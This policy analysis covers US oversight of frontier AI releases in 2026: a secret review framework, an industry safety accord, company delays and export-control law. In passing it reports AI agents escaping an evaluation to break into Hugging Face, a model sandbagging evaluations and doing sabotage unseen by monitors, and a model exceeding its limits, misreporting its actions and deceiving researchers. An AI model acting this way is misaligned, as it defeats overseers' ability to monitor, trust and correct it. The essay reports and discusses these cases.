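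At the meeting, officials did not let attendees scan or photograph the document. The companies are supposed to follow a detailed procedure, but Axios' sources said they were essentially relying on memory.

**Which models it covers.** The most detailed account is in Axios's *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which draws on people briefed on the August meetings. They said that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One source said the definition amounts to the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

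This differs from the order, which promised a threshold based on measured cyber capability and made no distinction between open and closed models. The classified benchmark might supply the precision that the framework lacks, but developers could not check that without seeing the threshold. According to Axios' sources, many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework.

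The framework excludes open models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. A developer can withdraw a closed model after launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, so review before release is more valuable for open-weight models. However, many strong open-weight models come from China, and a voluntary American procedure would have little influence over their developers.

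It is unclear why officials left open models out. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that Nvidia staff took part in the August meetings and that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open-source AI, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. It does not claim that Huang secured the exclusion.

During the 30-day review, officials would keep the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. The framework also limits employees' access to the models, although Axios does not specify whose employees. The limit seems more likely to apply to government staff, because the order attaches confidentiality and insider-risk requirements to the government's access. If it also covers the developer's staff, the review would burden companies more, since they normally use a new model internally well before launch.

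Several administration officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. This arrangement resembles the handling of GPT-5.6. It might bring in more kinds of expertise, but a developer could also receive conflicting answers with nobody to resolve them.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then examine something similar to what users will get, including its safeguards. But a developer would learn about any serious problem late, when fixing it is most likely to delay the launch.

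The final document has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. A few weeks before the August meeting, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face using models that included an unreleased one. A review that starts near the end of development would come too late for such an accident, so outsiders might learn about it only if the company reports it. Axios notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, while Congress has passed no equivalent law.

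The order requires officials to classify the benchmarking process, and a published test would be easier to game. But the order does not require them to keep the framework itself secret. Officials could publish the length of the review, the offices involved and the rules for choosing partners without revealing how they measure a model's hacking skill. The Next Web argued that a classified benchmark, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview together create a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot evaluate or challenge.

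By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Developers outside the process also had complaints. Allied governments know little about the framework, including whether they could qualify as trusted partners. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and there is no sign that the White House had released or revised it by early December.

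### The reviews of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test after the August meeting. OpenAI began offering the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, after a delay of its own. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so it should count as a covered frontier model under almost any definition.

Altman called the government's review of Astra a "productive process", but this is weak evidence that the framework works well. He used almost the same words about GPT-5.6 in July, before the framework existed, and OpenAI has good reason to stay friendly with its reviewers. There is apparently no public account of how long officials had access to Astra, which agencies tested it or whether their findings changed the release.

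After Astra's release, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to engage the government, who would review their models or how to tell whether a model was covered. A White House official replied that the government was still working with industry to implement the framework. OpenAI's review may therefore have been more like the informal talks of June than a fixed procedure.

Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September and withheld it from the general public. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google first gave the model to vetted cybersecurity experts through its Fairwind Program and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* links this access to the government's voluntary process for powerful models.

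Google planned to release Argon more widely only after testing with US agencies and a small group of trusted partners, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*. Paying API customers and subscribers to its $200-a-month plan would get access first, followed by other developers, businesses and paying consumers. Google did not give a date at the announcement.

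Google's release of Argon seems to have followed a different sequence from the one in the order, which would let the government use a model before other partners. Digital Trends reported on launch day that Google was still working with the government on access while a small group of testers used Argon. If that is accurate, officials and partners were testing the model at the same time, and the government's review ran before public release, as reporters had assumed in early coverage of the order. Google could do this without breaking any rule because the framework is voluntary.

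Google's announcement also gives no indication that officials asked for the limited release. Google attributed its "phased approach" to Argon's capabilities and said it would use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards. However, the government had intervened against two of Google's rivals that summer, and it is impossible to tell how much that influenced the plan.

### The White House Accord and the December deadlines

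The day before Google announced Argon, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them:

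- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers risks that the June order left out. Its controls apply to biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and they start during training, when an accident like the Hugging Face break-in could happen. But it gives the government no access to models and no role in choosing their first users, and it sets no rule about when a company may release a model. The companies supervise themselves, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they have no common government-appointed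 auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could pass their audits after quite different tests.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. But the accord's text says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), said the accord appeared to move in the opposite direction from the June order. That may overstate the change, since the two arrangements can operate together. Trump did not withdraw the order, and Google was taking part in the government's process the next day.

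On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group had adopted its charter by mid-October.

The original accord had no firm deadlines and left unclear what would happen to a company that failed to comply, as The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes. Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December to set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement that followed.

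Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies also agreed to announce by then how they would introduce controls that stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, includes a quotation that describes this announcement as "a roadmap and timeline". The companies can therefore meet the December deadline with a plan, before the controls are in place.

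The signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The White House said each company would also "aim to have" an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance. The News International says companies "must" hold this meeting, which is stronger than the White House's wording.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make it easier to notice whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, because the commitments that Reuters and Sputnik quote do not include publishing the audits. They also do not include delaying a model that fails an audit.

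## The view that developers should set the pace

In July the White House insisted that, by law, companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Some people think companies should keep making these decisions even as their models become more dangerous.

### Why companies might decide best

A developer's staff train, test and use a model well before officials see it, so they usually know the most about what it can do. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, accepted this in a post on X on 13 September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and said he would support them if their unreleased models worried them enough to slow down. He also told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

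Developers can also repair safeguards quickly, because a hosted model stays on their own servers. OpenAI says that when someone finds a new jailbreak for GPT-5.6, it reproduces the jailbreak, judges how serious it is, fixes it and adds it to future tests. A company with many customers probably also sees more cases where its safeguards obstruct legitimate work than a government laboratory with a few testers would.

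Sacks also argued that a company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack faces huge product-liability claims, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He therefore thought that slowing down after the Hugging Face break-in was "simply good business". On this view, developers have a financial reason to be careful even without a regulator.

A government hold also keeps useful tools from people who have done nothing wrong, as OpenAI complained in June. The company claimed GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If that is true, defenders had the most to gain from the model. This argument is stronger against a preview limited to about 20 companies than against staged release in general, since a larger preview could have reached many more defenders first.

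The argument about incentives is weaker than it looks because developers don't bear all the harm their models cause. When OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, they attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take the risk. Liability might compensate such a victim, but it works less well if nobody can trace the attack to a model, or if the damage is more than the developer can pay.

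### The argument against licensing

Under a licensing system, companies would routinely need government permission to release models. Sacks opposed any "regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". He presumably worried that a company could cite its licence when sued, and would then have less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.

Other critics argue that licensing protects the largest companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) disputes the common belief that companies want as few rules as possible, arguing that they lobby for rules that suit them. It cites reported spending of $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025. In its view, a restriction that Anthropic accepts voluntarily puts it at a disadvantage, but becomes an advantage if the state imposes it on competitors who find it harder to bear.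 The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that only wealthy, established companies could meet the requirements.

How far this objection holds depends on which models need a licence. If the rule covers only frontier models, companies like Anthropic and OpenAI will need licences first, and a start-up will need one only when its own model reaches that level. The objection is stronger for developers of open-weight models. They cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, so they could not meet many of the conditions that a regulator might set for a hosted one.

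Critics also doubt that regulators would predict dangers accurately. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that Amodei was OpenAI's research director when the company withheld GPT-2, and that the feared harms did not follow. OpenAI reversed that decision within nine months, and a licensing authority might have taken longer. However, a false alarm about fake news is weak evidence about whether current models can break into company networks.

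Another concern is who controls the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This complaint has some weight because the federal framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers or how officials reach their views.

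### Have companies held back without being asked?

If developers have good reasons to be careful, they should sometimes delay a model even when no government has asked them to. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all announced delays or restrictions since August.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI expanded its testing, moved it into isolated environments and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The government apparently did not ask for any of this. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay the release.

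OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Outsiders cannot tell how long the slowdown delayed the release, because OpenAI had not published a launch date. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber features for a small group of trusted testers.

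OpenAI therefore meant the limited stage to be shorter than the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, a less capable model that had stayed below the Critical threshold. It could justify this partly by its progress on safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what its developers or users want.

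But Astra was also harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI called for better auditing methods and released the model anyway. This result suggests that developers' knowledge of their models has gaps that can widen as models improve, though developers may still know their models best.

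OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-6.1 Astra update in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it had abandoned the launch and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report. The model was less inclined to avoid tasks than before, but it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits or accurately report what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Neither article mentions a government request.

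The cancellation is probably the best evidence for the developer view, because OpenAI withheld the whole model shortly before its developer conference, where it has presented new products in the past. Still, OpenAI may have given up less than it seems, since GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and the company had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is also a bad product, so commercial self-interest could explain the cancellation. A model that was dangerous to outsiders but pleased its customers would be a harder test.

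Google also seems to have decided on its own to release Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted cybersecurity experts, with no date for wider access, although it offered the government early access. Freedom Bunker, a weak source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but it is unclear whether Argon was one of them. If the report is right, Google's caution about Argon did little to slow its other releases.

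Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

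Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, for a different reason. It had found that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The six-week delay applies to pre-training, although Johnson's article describes it as a delay to a public release. Amodei gave no fixed length for the release pause.

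It is unclear which launches Anthropic delayed. CNN reported, in a story carried by Scripps News, that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. None of these reports mentions government pressure. They do describe commercial pressure against delaying, because Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delays.

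Nearly all the evidence for these decisions comes from the companies. They choose which delays to announce and how to explain them, and outsiders cannot count the models they launched on schedule despite similar doubts. A company can also gain from announcing a delay, because caution appeals to some customers, employees and politicians.

Apart from the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, these decisions also came after the government's interventions in June. Companies do sometimes hold back when a model fails their own tests, even if no official has told them to, but these decisions cannot show what companies would do if they had no reason to fear government intervention.

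### Competition and Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Astra came out in a week when Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better if they cooperated, but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does. If AI companies are in this position, each might prefer a general slowdown and still race, because slowing down alone would let rivals take its customers without keeping dangerous models off the market.

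Anthropic used similar reasoning in February 2026, when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios reports that the revision rolled back this commitment. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

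This concern is reasonable because a pause by the most careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. But the argument is most persuasive when models are dangerous and rivals are close behind, which is also when a promise to pause would matter most. If every company accepts the argument, none will pause first. OpenAI's framework has a comparable exception for when a less careful rival releases a high-risk system.

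Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run, which shows that it is still willing to slow down under competition, at least for six weeks. Amodei called that a substantial delay in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. However, Anthropic can end the delay whenever it judges its safeguards adequate, and the public cannot hold it to a particular standard.

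Amodei thinks competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

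There is some evidence that practices spread this way. When Anthropic promised in September to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI promised the same almost at once. But a company that admits evaluators gives up only some money and confidentiality, whereas one that copied Anthropic's six-week postponement might lose its place in the market. It is too early to tell whether any rival will copy the postponement.

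### Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace

The idea of a joint slowdown was circulating before Amodei took it up. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, set out four versions of a scheme in which developers would pause after finding dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, appoint a shared auditor whose findings would bind them all, or follow a legal requirement. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Around the same time, Altman said that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

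In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for acting now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him, and he worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio objects that he does not explain how he reached this prediction.

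Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He argued that researchers could have done little with extra time in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Current models display the problems that researchers need to study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time to improve alignment.

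His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

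Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, discusses what companies might agree to under the second. They might require a model with a certain capability, such as exploiting software flaws at a given success rate, to meet specified alignment standards before they develop or deploy it further. They might also limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI.

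Altman agreed with the general idea, and Musk, who runs xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a variation. The two governments whose cooperation mattered most were unreceptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

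Some critics questioned Amodei's motives. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" in 2025. But Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that sincerity does not settle the matter. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf did not want a company in that position to police itself or its industry.

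The outside evaluators may not be fully independent either. The American Conservative reports that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, will receive $1 billion from Anthropic over five years.

### The antitrust problem

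A company that slows down by itself does not break antitrust law, but an agreement between competitors to slow down might. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could see a pacing agreement as a promise to limit output. In 1984 the Supreme Court called restrictions on price and output "the paradigmatic examples" of what the Act was meant to prohibit.

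Much would depend on which of two tests the court applied. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and simple restrictions on output, as illegal "per se", whatever their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight think a safety justification would be unlikely to save an agreement in the first category. They suggest that companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but set their development schedules separately. However, separate schedules would leave the prisoner's dilemma in place.

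Existing antitrust exemptions give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, covers some joint research. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this difficulty in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause. Amodei acknowledged it in September, writing that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

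Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Sacks also saw no need for one, because he regarded Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly that could slow the frontier by deciding separately. If he is right about the duopoly, separate restraint is easier, since each company has only one close rival to watch. A formal agreement between two dominant companies would also look more like a cartel. But if Google, Meta or xAI can catch up quickly, a slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI would achieve much less.

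A waiver would solve the legal problem by giving the government a say in which limits companies could adopt. Amodei seems comfortable with that. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he wrote that the most effective way to pace development was to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

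## The view that the executive should decide case by case

In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration judged frontier models one at a time. It ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and took no action on GPT-5.5-Cyber. The White House still says companies decide when to release their models, so the argument for letting officials decide comes mostly from officials' statements about particular cases.

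### The case for official discretion

The government is more likely than a developer to know who is trying to obtain a model, though the developer may know the model itself best. Intelligence agencies track foreign hackers and cannot always tell a company what they have learned. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the Fable 5 order to worries about who might obtain the model. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

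Even a minor flaw could have been urgent if officials knew that a hostile intelligence service was ready to use the workaround. Anthropic's comparison with other models could not have ruled out such a threat, because it tested what the models could do, not who was using them. But officials have published no intelligence showing one. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the order. The letter from Rep. Liccardo's office offered a classified meeting if he needed one, so he could have justified the order to Congress without revealing secrets to the public.

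Capabilities can also jump from one model to the next. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. A rule based on the earlier model's abilities would probably have been out of date within months, whereas officials who examine each model can respond to what it does.

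Officials who decide case by case can also act quickly. Amazon's chief executive raised his concerns on a Thursday, and the Commerce Department sent its order the next afternoon. In between, officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). Ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and invites comments, takes far longer. Mark and Scher (2025) support licensing in *Governing AI R&D* but concede that agency procedure may be too slow for AI. Discretion can also speed up a model's return. Lutnick loosened the controls after 14 days and withdrew them after 18.

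Officials present this approach as lighter than regulation. On 1 October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulation and called for working more closely with industry to counter China and protect critical infrastructure (Starks, *National cyber director*, 2026). When the government restricted Fable 5, an official said Trump did not want to harm AI companies and still wanted them to innovate (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Occasional interventions may well burden the industry less than a permanent licensing office would, but companies find them harder to plan for because they cannot predict which models officials will target.

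### How export law reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department gets its power over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS usually publishes a list of items that need a licence, but it can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

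Lutnick's letter of 12 June went much further, requiring a licence before Anthropic could provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It also threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story.

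The letter cited two legal provisions. One, in the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the second provision odd, because it concerns specific countries and the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. The letter also did not explain how the models would help military intelligence. Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

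Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule exists because people take knowledge with them when they leave. For example, a company that shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in California may need the same licence it would need to send the design to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

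The rule is much harder to apply to a hosted model. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The order could cover that user only if access to the model was itself a "release" of technology. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology is not a release. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

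The government has two possible answers. The first relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. If foreign users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review questions this argument, comparing distillation to reverse engineering a program from object code, the version a computer runs. Reverse engineering is possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

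Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the other possibility, that the export rules cover a model's outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could count as technology. On 15 June he called the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that using a model remotely was an export. The letter, which Bloomberg published the next day, restricted the models themselves and did not mention outputs. Rozenshtein had thought the government would struggle to defend that broad reading.

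The breadth of the order also explains why Anthropic shut down entirely. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, and Anthropic could not tell users' citizenship from their location. Mistakes could have led to the penalties threatened in Lutnick's letter. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so, as Rozenshtein pointed out, it could have kept the models from some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

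The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it cut off allies just when they were supposed to use the models for cyber defence (The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026)). The government later showed that it could be more precise when, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted named partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

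No court decided whether the order was lawful, or whether using a hosted model can be an export, as the government argued. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and other laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risks and did not concede that he had lacked the authority.

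### Can a company refuse a request?

Executive Order 14409 says its review provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing. Axios reports that David Sacks secured this limit because he feared the biggest companies would capture a licensing system. Supporters of case-by-case decisions can therefore argue that a company is free to decline a request. OpenAI described its limited preview as voluntary.

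The events before the Fable 5 order make that freedom look doubtful. When officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, Amodei wanted more time and information and made no promise. Bessent told him on a call that he was making a "bad decision", and the order came shortly afterwards. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The official was arguing that the government had been patient, but other companies could reasonably conclude that a request may become an order within hours.

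OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later, along with a warning not to release GPT-5.6 without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. Lutnick also spoke of approval when he lifted the controls on 30 June, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A week later, a White House official insisted that OpenAI needed no permission. The two statements are consistent, because only Anthropic was under a binding order, but the distinction might not do much to reassure a developer planning its next launch.

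Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan, who quote both, add that critics worry the government could favor some companies over others, because there are no published criteria and no way to appeal. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

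These critics may exaggerate how much pressure every company feels. A developer can have its own reasons to cooperate, such as free testing by government experts or the hope of federal contracts. OpenAI also said it wanted a phased release because of how much capability had increased. Published accounts of Lutnick's call to Altman mention a warning but no penalty. The best evidence that requests are voluntary would be a company that refused one, released its model and suffered no consequences, but there is apparently no public example of this.

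### The First Amendment and the role of Congress

A restriction on releasing a model may also be a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher examined this question nine months before the Fable 5 order, considering a law under which developers would need approval to release a model. They think the answer depends on which part of the system the government restricts:

- **Algorithms**, the methods for training and running a model, probably have First Amendment protection, because researchers use code to communicate ideas. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a district court accepted this argument from a researcher who needed a licence to publish encryption software. The case does not bind other courts, and its reasoning applies narrowly to software used in academic research.
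- **Weights** probably do not have that protection. They resemble object code more than an academic paper, since they give instructions to a machine and people cannot read them for ideas.
- **Outputs** are probably protected when people use a model as a tool to express themselves. The model does not have speech rights of its own.

On this analysis, the government could restrict exports of weights with less constitutional risk than it could restrict use of a hosted model. The Fable 5 order restricted use of a hosted model, and it also took a writing and research tool away from American users, who were not its target. In its complaint, Legion made the related argument that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which another federal law protects from some trade restrictions.

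The government can sometimes require a licence even for protected speech. A "prior restraint" stops expression before it happens. Courts presume that a classic prior restraint, such as a ban on publishing research, is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat limits on model releases or API access more leniently, as "administrative" prior restraints, because a licensing procedure can protect the developers who apply.

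That argument supports one-off orders less strongly. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but it gave no reasons and applied "until further notice". Mark and Scher want the government to restrict dangerous models, so they may be too optimistic about licensing. Even so, they rely on procedural protections that the June order largely lacked.

They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license models. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance. Deciding who may use the most capable AI models could easily qualify, and the 2018 Act does not mention such models.

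The government can reply that Congress deliberately gave it broad powers over exports because nobody could list every future technology in advance. Harvard Law Review accepts that Congress has apparently ratified the deemed-export rule by leaving it in place. But that rule applies only if technology is released, and whether that happened is in dispute. The House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies. Under Secretary Kessler later said that the law required no interagency review.

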